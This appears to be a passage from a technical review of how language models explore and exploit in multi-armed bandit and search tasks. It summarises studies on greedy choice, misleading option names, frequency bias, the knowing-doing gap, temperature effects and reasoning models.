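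Their answer separates the number of responses that someone must score from the number that the model must generate. An algorithm that picks informative responses to test can need few scores even if coverage is poor. But any algorithm that obtains its responses by sampling from the model has to generate a number of them that grows with the coverage factor, up to a ceiling set by how strongly the reward tilts the ideal distribution. So if the model almost never produces the right option, choosing carefully which responses to test doesn't remove the need to generate many. Foster and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with fixed features, so the result is only a guide to how large neural networks behave.

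*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) changed how likely small Qwen models were to produce a target answer, then trained them with a reward for matching it exactly. A model that had first learned the correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified one stalled near 10%. The unmodified model almost never produced the full derivation, so it received almost no reward to learn from. A low starting probability on one prompt doesn't necessarily prevent learning, though. As *TailSFT* (2026) points out, a model that trains on many prompts may carry over what it learns on easy ones to harder ones.

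### Why greed can work among many options

Concentrating on a few options can be the best policy even when thousands remain untried. If a task has 10,000 rounds and 5,000 options whose average rewards range evenly from 0 to 1, trying every option once uses half the rounds and loses about 2,500 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option. Trying a random hundred once each loses about 50. The best of that hundred is on average about 0.01 worse than the best of all, which adds up to roughly 100 units over the whole task.

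*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* shows that UCB is close to optimal when there are fewer arms than the square root of the number of rounds, which here is 100. When there are more, an agent should choose only from a random subset of about that size. Greedy choice within the subset is then close to optimal if rewards are either 0 or 1. The proven guarantee is weaker for many other kinds of reward, but in simulations with normally distributed rewards, greedy choice within a random subset still beat both UCB and posterior sampling, whether or not those also used a subset.

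Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show what greed depends on. For any margin ε, they prove that the regret of the greedy rule is at most

$$T e^{-N_\varepsilon \varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_k \Delta_k$$

where *K* is the number of arms, *N<sub>ε</sub>* is the number of arms within ε of the best, and Δ<sub>k</sub> is how far arm *k* falls short of the best. The first term covers the risk that all the near-best arms have an unlucky start. For a margin of 0.1 and a single near-best arm, the exponential is 0.995, so the bound offers no protection at all. With 1,000 near-best arms it is 0.007. The second term is the price of settling for a near-best arm, and the last two are the price of trying the bad ones and dropping them.

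The length of the task matters as much as the number of good arms. In a short task, the greedy rule may already have settled on a near-best arm while UCB is still working through its initial trials. UCB eventually does better, but Jedor and colleagues warn that this can take extremely long. In one problem with a continuous range of options, their guarantee for the greedy rule is better than that of an algorithm with the optimal growth rate until about round 12,000. If it isn't known in advance how smoothly reward varies across options, the greedy rule's guarantee stays better until about round 10<sup>46</sup>. These figures compare worst-case guarantees, which can differ a lot from actual performance.

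The greedy rule loses its advantage when there are few good arms. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms* reports a simulation where each arm's reward depended on the circumstances of the round. The greedy rule did well with 300 arms and much worse with 8. Banihashem and colleagues prove that with two arms the rule typically fails permanently, even if every user of a shared system explores a little during a short session. Failure is rarer when one arm is much better than the other. In an example from Jedor and colleagues, two arms give a reward 90% and 10% of the time, and an unlucky first round locks the greedy rule onto the wrong arm in only 1% of cases.

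Good arms can also be rare among thousands. In the example with 5,000 arms, about 10% of arms are within 0.1 of the top. If the share within ε of the top were instead proportional to ε<sup>4</sup>, only about one arm in 10,000 would be that close, and regret would grow at least roughly as fast as *T*<sup>0.8</sup> under any algorithm. Constants aside, that is about 1,600 units over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 under the even spread. Searching for the one input that crashes a program is probably closer to the case where good arms are rare, while finding an acceptable restaurant is closer to the even spread.

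An agent that needs only an acceptable option can satisfice, which means giving up on the best one from the start. Russo and Van Roy developed a version of posterior sampling in which the agent's benchmark is an option it has defined as good enough. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms* includes a simpler satisficing rule, which keeps using an arm until its average reward falls below a threshold and then switches to a new one. With a well-chosen threshold, the rule's regret is similar to that of greedy choice from a random subset of arms.

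Satisficing also greatly reduces the delay caused by a mistaken belief, if the tilt is moderate. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 actions are good enough, and none of them is among the model's ten favorites. Without any tilt, the model needs 20 draws on average to find an acceptable action. It needs about 40 if each favorite is 100 times as likely to be drawn as each other action, and about 2,000 if each is 10,000 times as likely. The favorable results for greedy choice from a random subset therefore apply to a model's candidate set only if good options are as common in that set as among all the actions.

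### Language models as explorers and as exploiters

Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploitation and exploration separately. For exploitation, they gave a model a record of past choices and rewards and had it pick the best arm for the next round. For exploration, they had it suggest a few candidates from a very large set, and an ordinary bandit algorithm then chose among them.

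The simplest exploitation task listed past rewards for each of five arms. The right answer was the arm with the highest average, so the task required only arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long histories and small differences between the arms. The GPT-5 models did well, and GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on any test. Misreading the record may therefore explain part of the older models' failure in full bandit tasks, but it can't be a general explanation for newer models.

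Next, the researchers made the best arm depend on a context. In their story, numbers on a screen affected the reward from each button, and the model had to work out the best button for a new set of numbers. No model beat linear regression, a standard statistical method for fitting straight lines to data, even with only two numbers and two buttons. The GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size but were too slow or too expensive for the larger experiments.

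GPT-4 with a code interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without one, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and less than five minutes without the interpreter. Shortening the history also helped. Harris and Slivkins tried showing the model only the past rounds most similar to the current one, replacing groups of similar rounds with their averages, and combining the two. With these methods, and with a history of 4,000 rounds, two numbers and two buttons, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time when it answered directly and about 60% to 85% when it reasoned in writing first.

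These fixes helped less in harder tasks. With five numbers and five buttons, GPT-4o chose correctly about 60% of the time with the best kind of summary, but with another it was close to random guessing. A second version of the task used words, with objects in a room as the context and actions such as eating the food or leaving. Reward was no longer linear, so regression was right only about 70% of the time, but it still clearly beat every model, including GPT-5.2. GPT-4o with a code interpreter did worst of all, which suggests that access to code isn't enough if a model picks the wrong method. Coding agents in late 2026 can fit a regression themselves, so the gap for numerical tasks may have closed, but these experiments did not test them.

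Models were much more useful for suggesting candidates. In the first exploration task, the options were 1,682 movies and the rewards came from the ratings of 943 users. A model suggested 10 or 19 movies, and UCB then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. These are the average total rewards:

| Source of the candidates | 10 movies | 19 movies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
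| Random movies | 570 | 600 |
| One random movie per genre | – | 617 |

Even two small, older models beat the alternatives by 18% to 29% with ten movies, and beat the genre method by about 10% with 19 movies. The models' knowledge of which movies people tend to like could explain this. Harris and Slivkins got similar rewards when they told the models to ignore popularity, but the experiments on value bias show that such an instruction doesn't guarantee that the influence is gone.

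In the second task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and suggested titles for it. The reward was how similar in meaning a suggestion was to the paper's real title, as measured by another language model. The test used ten papers from each of 41 fields, all too recent for GPT-4o to have seen in training. In six of the fields, mostly in physics, five suggestions earned average rewards of 0.68 to 0.83. A retrieval method that picked the titles of other relevant papers earned 0.39 to 0.52. The comparison favors GPT-4o because it could write a title to fit the abstract, while the retrieval method could only reuse existing titles.

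A single suggestion from GPT-4o scored 0.63 to 0.81 in those six fields, and four more suggestions added less than 0.05 on average. The task is therefore a weak test of whether a model can produce usefully different candidates.

The third task comes closer to that. GPT-4 wrote ten open-ended questions, such as what it means to live a fulfilling life, and a contrarian answer to each. The reward was similarity to the contrarian answer. Four models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, scored about 0.5 to 0.6, usually doing best with three or four suggestions, while random points in the space of meanings scored less than 0.1. But almost any sensible answer is closer to the target than a random point, because it is on the same subject, so the result doesn't establish that the models came up with the contrarian view.

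Harris and Slivkins also varied how they asked for candidates in the title and question tasks. They requested them all at once or one at a time, with or without encouraging diversity, and the rewards were similar. In all three tasks, an option's wording was a good guide to its reward, so the experiments measured how much prior knowledge helps when it is mostly right.

### When names point the wrong way

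In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) studied what happens when an option's wording is a poor predictor of its reward. They use the term "semantic prior" for an expectation about reward that comes from an option's name or description. A standard bandit algorithm has no semantic prior, because it treats the options as interchangeable until it has tried them.

Their task could hardly be simpler. There were three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the model had ten turns. In the main experiments the rewards had no random variation, so one trial revealed everything about an arm. The prompt listed how often the model had chosen each arm and its average reward so far. Only the story and the names changed. The model was either playing an abstract bandit, choosing which field to plant or recommending clothes to a customer. The arms had one of four types of name:

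- random strings, such as "f4tjo5";
- words of praise, neutral words and insults, such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive";
- explicit ranks, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward";
- names that call on knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", or a parka and a tank top for a customer in a cold climate.

In the helpful version, the attractive name belonged to the best arm. In the misleading version, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms. They ran each condition ten times with Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Regret ran from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. These are the results for the clothing story, with the helpful version first and the misleading one second:

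| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| World knowledge | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Praise and insults | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

UCB scored 0.15, which is exactly the loss from trying every arm once and then staying with the best (75 units out of a possible 500). Compared with UCB, helpful names can therefore lower an agent's loss by at most 0.15, while misleading ones can raise it by up to 0.85. The example with a thousand actions has the same imbalance.

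Trusting the names of actions becomes a worse strategy as tasks get longer. An agent that always trusts the names loses 50 units per turn when they are swapped, whereas an agent that tries every action loses 75 units once. Trusting the names is better on average only if they are right more than 85% of the time over ten turns, or more than 98.5% of the time over 100 turns.

Qwen's results are the clearest evidence that names suppress exploration. In the clothing story, it tried all three arms in every run when they were labeled with random strings, but an average of 1.4 when they had misleading clothing names. OLMo explored little whatever the names were, and the names mainly determined which arm it got stuck on. Even with random strings, it tried 1.2 arms on average, and its regret of 0.47 is about what an agent would get by picking an arm at random and staying with it.

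The explicit ranks have a huge effect, but it is weaker evidence of poor judgment than its size suggests. An agent that reads "Highest Reward" and then receives 25 cannot know that 75 is available, so if it believes the label, it is right to stay. Praise does not imply that an action has the highest reward, so the effect of misleading praise, 0.34 for Qwen and 0.90 for OLMo, is harder to justify.

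Only the clothing names affected Gemini much. In one run it had tried a flannel shirt, which gave a reward of 25, and a midweight T-shirt, which gave 50, but never the tank top, which would have given 75. Its reasoning included the claim that the tank top was "objectively the worst choice" for a cold climate. It then chose the flannel shirt again, on the grounds that the shirt suited the weather and might do better than it had so far. The evidence against the flannel shirt was already conclusive, but Gemini had no way to determine this because the prompt described the rewards as random draws.

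It isn't clear why Gemini resisted the other names. Austin and colleagues limited the two other models to 150 tokens of reasoning but set no limit for Gemini, so the difference could come from the model or from the reasoning limit. Gemini's resistance also weakened with more options. In the abstract bandit with misleading ranks, its regret rose from 0.27 with three arms to 0.60 with five, and it tried fewer than three of the five.

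With the misleading clothing names, a warning that names might be misleading cut Gemini's regret from 0.56 to 0.18. The warning barely changed OLMo's regret, from 0.91 to 0.905, and only adding an instruction to explore lowered it to 0.41. With helpful names, the warning and the instruction usually made results worse because the models tested options they had been right to ignore.

The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative. Subtracting 100 from every reward changed the arms' rewards to −25, −50 and −75 but kept their ranking and the differences between them the same. With misleading ranks in the clothing story, Qwen then tried all three arms instead of 1.3, and its regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15. With misleading clothing names, regret fell from 0.86 to 0.46 for Qwen, from 0.91 to 0.38 for OLMo and from 0.56 to 0.27 for Gemini.

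To locate the change, Austin and colleagues fixed the first choice and its reward, varied that reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and recorded whether the model switched arms on the next turn. Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero, while Gemini did so only with the clothing names. The size of the reward had no consistent effect in this test, but in the main experiment, dividing the positive rewards by 100 cut Qwen's regret with misleading ranks from 0.90 to 0.35 in the clothing story.

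Austin and colleagues suggest that the models judge a reward against the scale they expect from their training data. If an agent starts with an estimate of about zero for each untried arm, it will try another arm after a reward of −25 but not after a reward of 25, even if it is purely greedy. The optimistic player in Russo and colleagues' simulation explores for the same reason. With ten runs per condition, small differences between the models mean little, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.15 is too large to put down to chance.

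## Greedy choice after feedback

A language model can also settle early when option names carry no information, because of how it responds to rewards. Older and smaller models often stick with the best option they have tried while others remain untried, sometimes right after calculating that an untried one is better. Written reasoning reduces this tendency, and some recent models handle small bandit problems about as well as UCB. In larger search problems, models from 2026 still explore poorly, but not always because they are greedy.

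### The first tests of GPT-4

In 2024, *Can large language models explore in-context?* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a choice between five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. In each of 100 rounds, the prompt listed the model's past choices and rewards, and the model picked a button.

The researchers made 32 prompts by combining five two-way choices. Each prompt described either buttons or advertisements, and either included a hint about the need to balance exploration and exploitation or used neutral wording. It either listed every past round or summarized each arm's number of trials and average reward. The model had to give either a single arm or a probability for each arm, and either wrote out its reasoning or gave only the answer.

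Total reward is a noisy measure of exploration in an experiment this short, because an agent that never explores may happen to start with the best arm. The researchers therefore counted suffix failures, which are runs where the agent never chooses the best arm after some point, usually halfway through. Running such an agent for longer probably won't help, because it can't learn that an arm is the best without choosing it.

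GPT-4 was expensive to run, so the researchers gave it only ten of the main configurations, with ten runs each. These are some of the results, along with the share of rounds in which the player chose the arm with the best average so far:

| Player | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best-looking arm |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Posterior sampling | 1% | 62% |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
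| GPT-4, with a summary | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, with a summary, a hint and reasoning | 30% | 93% |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |

The last row shows the only configuration of any model that explored well. In a longer test of 40 runs with 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs. Replacing the summary with the raw history raised that to 12%. GPT-4 also avoided suffix failures when asked for a probability for each arm, but it kept choosing all five arms at similar rates instead of focusing on the best one.

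GPT-4 failed about equally often with the basic prompt and with the prompt that included a summary, but apparently for different reasons. With the summary, it was almost perfectly greedy. With the basic prompt's raw list, it chose the best-looking arm in only about half the rounds, so greediness can't be the whole explanation. It may have misread the history, since Harris and Slivkins found that GPT-4 was poor at picking out the best arm from a long record.

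Settling early did not visibly hurt the typical run over 100 rounds. On a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse arm and 1 means always choosing the best, the median reward was 0.63 for GPT-4 with the basic prompt, 0.55 for UCB and 0.47 for the one successful configuration. But the median does not show how badly the worst runs went. When the researchers extended the basic prompt to 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs and fell well behind UCB.

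### How many arms a model tries

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of such failures in Gemma2, Google's 2024 family of open models. They tested versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B) on 64 bandit problems, each with colored buttons and lasting 50 rounds. Each button's average reward was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual rewards varied around that average.

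The study measured exploration by action coverage, the share of available actions the agent has tried at least once. With ten arms and written reasoning, the 2B model covered 40% of actions, and the 9B and 27B models covered 65%. With 20 arms, the largest models covered only 45%. Without written reasoning, models of all three sizes covered about 25% of ten arms.

Coverage stopped growing after about ten rounds. The models assigned very high probabilities to arms that had already given high rewards, which left little chance of trying a new one. In a follow-up with 100 rounds and ten arms, coverage stayed flat, so the agents were not simply delaying exploration.

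Low coverage reduces the total reward in some of these problems but not in others. Suppose the rewards had no random variation, and an agent tried some of the arms once each and then stayed with the best of them. With ten arms and 50 rounds, it would earn about 47 units on average after trying four arms, 57 after trying six or seven, and 62 after trying all ten. With 20 arms and the same 50 rounds, it would earn about 61 units after trying nine and 56 after trying them all. Trying all 20 would earn more than trying nine only in tasks longer than about 63 rounds.

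The experiments fit this calculation. With 20 arms, the untrained 9B and 27B models finished with less regret than UCB, which must use 20 of its 50 rounds to try each arm once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short task and consider 50 rounds too few for 20 arms. But an agent that really had only 50 rounds would be right to leave some arms untried, as in problems with very many arms where greedy choice does well.

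Coverage also leveled off in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, though at different levels. With 20 arms, the best Llama model covered 65% of them and the best Qwen model 35%. Larger models didn't always explore more. With ten arms, the 7B version of Qwen2.5 covered more of them than the 14B version.

How the prompt described the options also affected coverage. When they were numbered arms instead of colored buttons, Gemma2 27B covered almost 90% of the arms when there were ten and 60% when there were 20. This improvement was about as large as that from moving from the 2B model to the 27B model with colored buttons. Neither colors nor numbers reveal anything about the rewards, so a coverage figure describes a model with a particular prompt, and the same model may explore much more or less with another.

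### Copying the most frequent action

Language models sometimes repeat an action regardless of its reward. To isolate this behavior, Schmied and colleagues generated short histories of random choices, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and recorded the model's next choice. They counted that choice as frequency bias only if the model picked the most frequent action when another action in the history had a higher reward.

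The 2B model picked the frequent action 96% of the time and became more certain as repetitions increased. The 27B model picked it only 14% of the time, became less certain with more repetitions, and mostly chose greedily instead. The larger model therefore responded to rewards, which is an improvement, but it still neglected arms it had never tried.

Frequency bias and greediness call for different remedies. If an agent's log contains the same failing command many times, a model with frequency bias becomes more likely to issue it again, so deleting the repetitions could help. A greedy model would abandon the failing command as soon as it had seen a better one, but it would still need something to make it try new commands.

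### Correct calculations, greedy choices

A model might explore too little because it doesn't know how to explore. To test this, Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm in each round, calculate every button's score and choose according to the scores. They gave it up to 2,048 tokens per round, eight times the usual limit. They left out the smaller models because those had trouble with the calculations.

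The model's reasoning counted as correct if it gave the right button the highest score. By that standard, 87% of its reasoning was correct, yet the model still mostly chose greedily. This is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another.

The paper gives the share of greedy choices as both 58% and 64% because the first figure covers all rounds and the second covers only rounds in which the model reasoned correctly. In 58% of all rounds, the model reasoned correctly but chose greedily. In another 22%, it reasoned correctly and followed the algorithm, and in 11% it reasoned correctly but did something else. Its reasoning was therefore correct in about 90% of rounds, slightly more than the 87% given in the text. In those rounds, 64% of choices were greedy and only 24% followed the algorithm.

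A choice counted as greedy if it had the highest UCB score among the buttons already tried but not the highest score overall. Greedy choices were therefore possible only while some buttons were still untried. UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, because the formula divides by the number of trials, so each greedy choice broke the algorithm's simplest rule, which is to try every button once before repeating any.

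The 87% is also less impressive than it sounds, because while any button remains untried, a model can correctly give it the highest score just by writing "infinity" next to it, even if the other numbers are wrong. In the one response that Schmied and colleagues print in full, the model had tried two of the buttons. It made several arithmetic mistakes but correctly gave the untried buttons infinite scores.

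It then wrote that the green button had the highest score, contradicting its own calculation. It added that the untried buttons were "highly prioritized for exploration" but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try". The mistake was already in the written reasoning, and the action followed from it. If this response is typical, "knowing" means producing the right intermediate values, and the gap is between those values and the conclusion the model draws from them.

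Explicit instructions to prioritize untried buttons and hints that an infinite score always beats a finite one gave similar results, so stronger wording did not solve the problem. All of this evidence comes from one 27B model from 2024, so it doesn't show that much stronger models have the same gap.

### Training, bonuses and trying every arm first

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning. The models wrote their reasoning, chose an arm and received its reward. Training made the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The researchers tested the models on bandit problems that were not in the training data.

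For the 2B model, coverage of ten arms first fell and then rose, ending 12 percentage points higher than before training. Coverage of 20 arms rose by 13 points. Frequency bias also weakened. In histories with at most ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, but it remained high in histories with many repetitions.

Training clearly lowered regret for the 2B model, but the evidence for the 9B model is mixed. The main text reports that training lowered its regret too, while the appendix reports that the untrained version did better in the main comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest that 50 rounds may have been too few for the extra exploration to reduce regret.

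Written reasoning was essential to these gains. Without it, the trained 2B model barely matched an untrained model that reasoned in writing. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. Training on examples of UCB's choices worked better still, with regret close to UCB's, but it requires an algorithm that can already explore the task well.

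Lower regret doesn't necessarily mean a trained model has learned to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained bandit agents got more reward than the original model but had more suffix failures, which are runs where the agent never chooses the best arm after some point. This happened because the trained agents chose the best arm either almost always or almost never.

Schmied and colleagues also compared seven additions meant to improve exploration, such as taking a random action 10% of the time, summarizing the history, and having the model review its answer. One of the two that stood out was giving the 2B model an extra reward of 1 during training whenever it chose an untried arm. This raised its coverage from about 50% to 70% and brought its regret closer to UCB's.

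The biggest improvement came from trying every arm once before the model made any choices of its own. This nearly closed the gap to UCB, and the researchers conclude that the models act "near-optimally" when they have enough information. In these tasks, the models were therefore weak mainly at gathering information.

That conclusion depends on the task being easy after the first ten rounds. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, an agent that tried ten arms once, picked the one with the highest reward and never reconsidered would then average 1.09 per round. The best arm would average 1.54 and a random one 0. Much of the gain from trying every arm therefore requires almost no skill. The result doesn't show that the models would keep testing uncertain arms in a longer task. An agent that can write any command also has no complete list of arms to try.

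Listing the legal moves in the prompt had a similar benefit in tic-tac-toe. Training raised the 2B model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Without the list, the trained model reached only 0.45.

### What temperature changes

In the 2024 tests with the basic prompt, raising the temperature did little to keep GPT-4 from settling early. Going from 0 to 1 lowered its suffix failures from 50% to 40%.

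A larger increase can have a much bigger effect. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tested Llama-3.1 8B on a similar bandit with 500 rounds and 20 runs per setting:

| Player | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
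| Greedy rule | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

The figures for temperatures 0 and 0.7 suggest that the model picked one arm in each run and stayed with it for all 500 rounds. That is worse than the greedy rule, which tries every arm once. Between 1 and 1.5, the added randomness made the model switch arms, and it did better than the greedy rule. Its regret was still about twice UCB's because the randomness also kept it from consistently using the best arm. Lowering the temperature gradually from 2 to 0 gave a regret of 37.2, which was no better.

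In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) argue that temperature changes how a model's behavior looks but not its underlying strategy. They had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets, X and Y, in 200 runs of 100 rounds for each setting. The models could answer with only one token, so they could not write out their reasoning.

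When both planets had a 25% chance of reward, the models usually chose X first and then stuck with one planet. At temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least four-fifths of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of unrewarded rounds, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

Wang and colleagues then fitted a simple learning model to the choices. It keeps a value *V* for each planet and updates the value of the chosen one after each reward *r*:

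$$V_{\text{new}} = V + A(r - V)$$

$$P(\text{choose } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(V_Y - V_X)}}$$

*A* is the learning rate, and τ measures how strictly the player chooses the planet with the higher value. In nearly every setting, the best fit had a low *A* and a τ close to 5, the highest value allowed, which means the models learned slowly and chose almost deterministically. Changing the temperature barely affected these estimates, except for Gemini at a temperature of 2 when one planet was better, where τ fell to about 0.9 and Gemini earned 50 rewards per run, compared with 74 at temperature 0.

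The limit on τ weakens the claim that the strategy stayed the same. With τ at 5 and a value difference of 0.25, the formula gives a 22% chance of choosing the lower-valued planet, which is far more switching than the models showed at temperature 0. The true τ was probably well above 5 in many settings, and the estimates would not have shown a drop from 50 to 10, for example.

Neither version of the task penalized rigidity, either. When the planets were equally rewarding, no choice was better than another. In the other version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, so the models' habit of starting with X led them to the better planet. In their better settings, they earned 73 to 74 rewards, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing X. A version with Y as the better planet would have been a harder test.

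The studies suggest that raising the temperature moderately has little effect when a model strongly favors one arm. Raising it a lot can force the model to explore, but can also make it choose arms that earlier feedback has already shown to be bad.

### Remembering the winner of each comparison

An agent can also misjudge options it has tried. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) studies relative value bias, a tendency to remember an option by how it compared with the alternatives at the time instead of by how much it paid. For example, an agent might learn about a slot machine that pays $30 alongside one that pays $35, and a machine that pays $20 alongside one that pays $15. If it remembers only which machine paid more in each pair, it may later prefer the $20 machine to the $30 one.

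The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five tasks of this kind. During training, the models chose within fixed groups of two or three machines and saw the rewards of every machine in the group. They then chose between the machines in every possible pair, without further feedback. One prompt listed only the past rewards, and another added a comparison of the rewards in each round.

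The added comparisons raised accuracy within the original groups from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the later test from 77% to 73%. With the plain list, the models chose past winners more often than an ideal player would in two of the five tasks, and with the comparisons they did so in four. In one task, an ideal player would choose the past winner 63% of the time, while the models did so 72% of the time with the plain list and 93% with the comparisons.

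Because the models saw the rewards of all machines in the group, this bias is not a failure to explore, but it could still make an agent settle on the wrong option later. An approach that came second in a strong group may be the best one available once the favorite stops working, but an agent that recorded only that the approach "lost" has little reason to return to it. Hayes and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and told the models not to explain their choices, so the size of the bias may differ in models that reason first.

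### Newer models and reasoning

The tests above mostly used small models, short tasks and options without meaning, and several didn't allow reasoning. Later studies use stronger models but also change the task, so they don't directly show whether GPT-4's failures with the five buttons persist in the best models of late 2026. Results have improved on small problems, at least. For example, Austin and colleagues tested three models, and two did about as well as UCB when the arms had meaningless names.

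In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasoning by comparing three ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They distinguished random exploration, which is switching unpredictably, from directed exploration, which is choosing an option because its value is uncertain. In a task with two options and ten rounds, the reasoning models showed about as much of both kinds as people did.

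The second task had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so an agent had to keep checking arms it had abandoned. Reasoning again increased directed exploration, but not to the human level. The models' regret was comparable to people's in some cases, but people had the lowest regret overall and beat standard bandit algorithms. An agent whose tools or websites change over time faces the same kind of problem, and trying every option once at the start won't solve it.

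Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separately measured how players gather evidence and how they use it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time, while the others showed red or green equally often. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to say which button was unusual. Only that answer counted, so players had no reward to exploit while pressing buttons.

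Across eight models, switching from low to high reasoning effort, or from short to long reasoning, reduced the loss from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0. Several models with long reasoning used their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model gathered worse evidence than people.

This supports the idea that gathering information is the weaker skill, but it isn't evidence of greediness. The best policy in this task is to keep pressing the button that seems most likely to be the unusual one. Without long reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of earlier results. It failed to follow up on the most likely button, which is nearly the opposite of settling too early.

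*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on searches with many possible options. The models chose batches of experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis, and the results came from existing datasets. No language model setup was clearly better than the average statistical method across all of these areas.

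The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, yet their choices stayed close to candidates already in the prompt. With reasoning on, they covered less of the search space than a method that randomly changes one feature of the best candidate so far. Stronger stated intentions to explore did not correlate with rarer or more novel choices. Removing the history of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration.

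Akke and colleagues describe this as a gap in competence, not a knowing-doing gap. In their view, the models sincerely intend to explore and choose what they say they will choose, but fail to recognize which candidates would be informative. The strong agreement between the beliefs in the traces and the actual selections supports this. But a word that appears in nine out of ten traces may be partly a stock phrase. The traces are therefore weaker evidence that the models intend to explore than the selections are that they stay close to what they have already tried.

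The models changed their choices in response to new results, and their beliefs moved more than the evidence justified. Too much reliance on prior knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of exploration here. A tool that reported the uncertainty about each candidate helped somewhat, but the models still explored less than the statistical methods the tool was based on.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested some of the newest models on a related choice between measuring a new candidate and repeating a measurement of a promising one. Each candidate was one of 160,000 four-letter strings, and the environment accepted only 7% of them. An agent had 60 slots for measurements, which had some random error, and then had to name its best candidate. All five models ran without tools and had no memory beyond the history in the prompt.

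The task had one version with artificial data and others with real protein data and scrambled names. The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that tries small changes to its best candidate and sometimes repeats a measurement. The table shows the share of slots used for repeat measurements and the true value of the final choice, for the artificial data and the protein GB1. The best possible value was 8.76 in both.

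| Player | Repeats, artificial | Final choice | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The amount of repetition hardly affected the models' final choices on the artificial data, but it affected them greatly on GB1. Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of only 3.9 different candidates per run there, and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the simple rule, and its small lead is uncertain.

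Karim and Keon found that this heavy repetition, which looks like greediness, was mainly a failure to propose options. The models repeated measurements largely because they had run out of new candidates they considered worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced repetition in all three of the models that repeated most. On GB1, it also closed most of the gap between the simple rule and the two weakest models. A running summary of the measurements changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, as did an explanation of how the artificial data worked.

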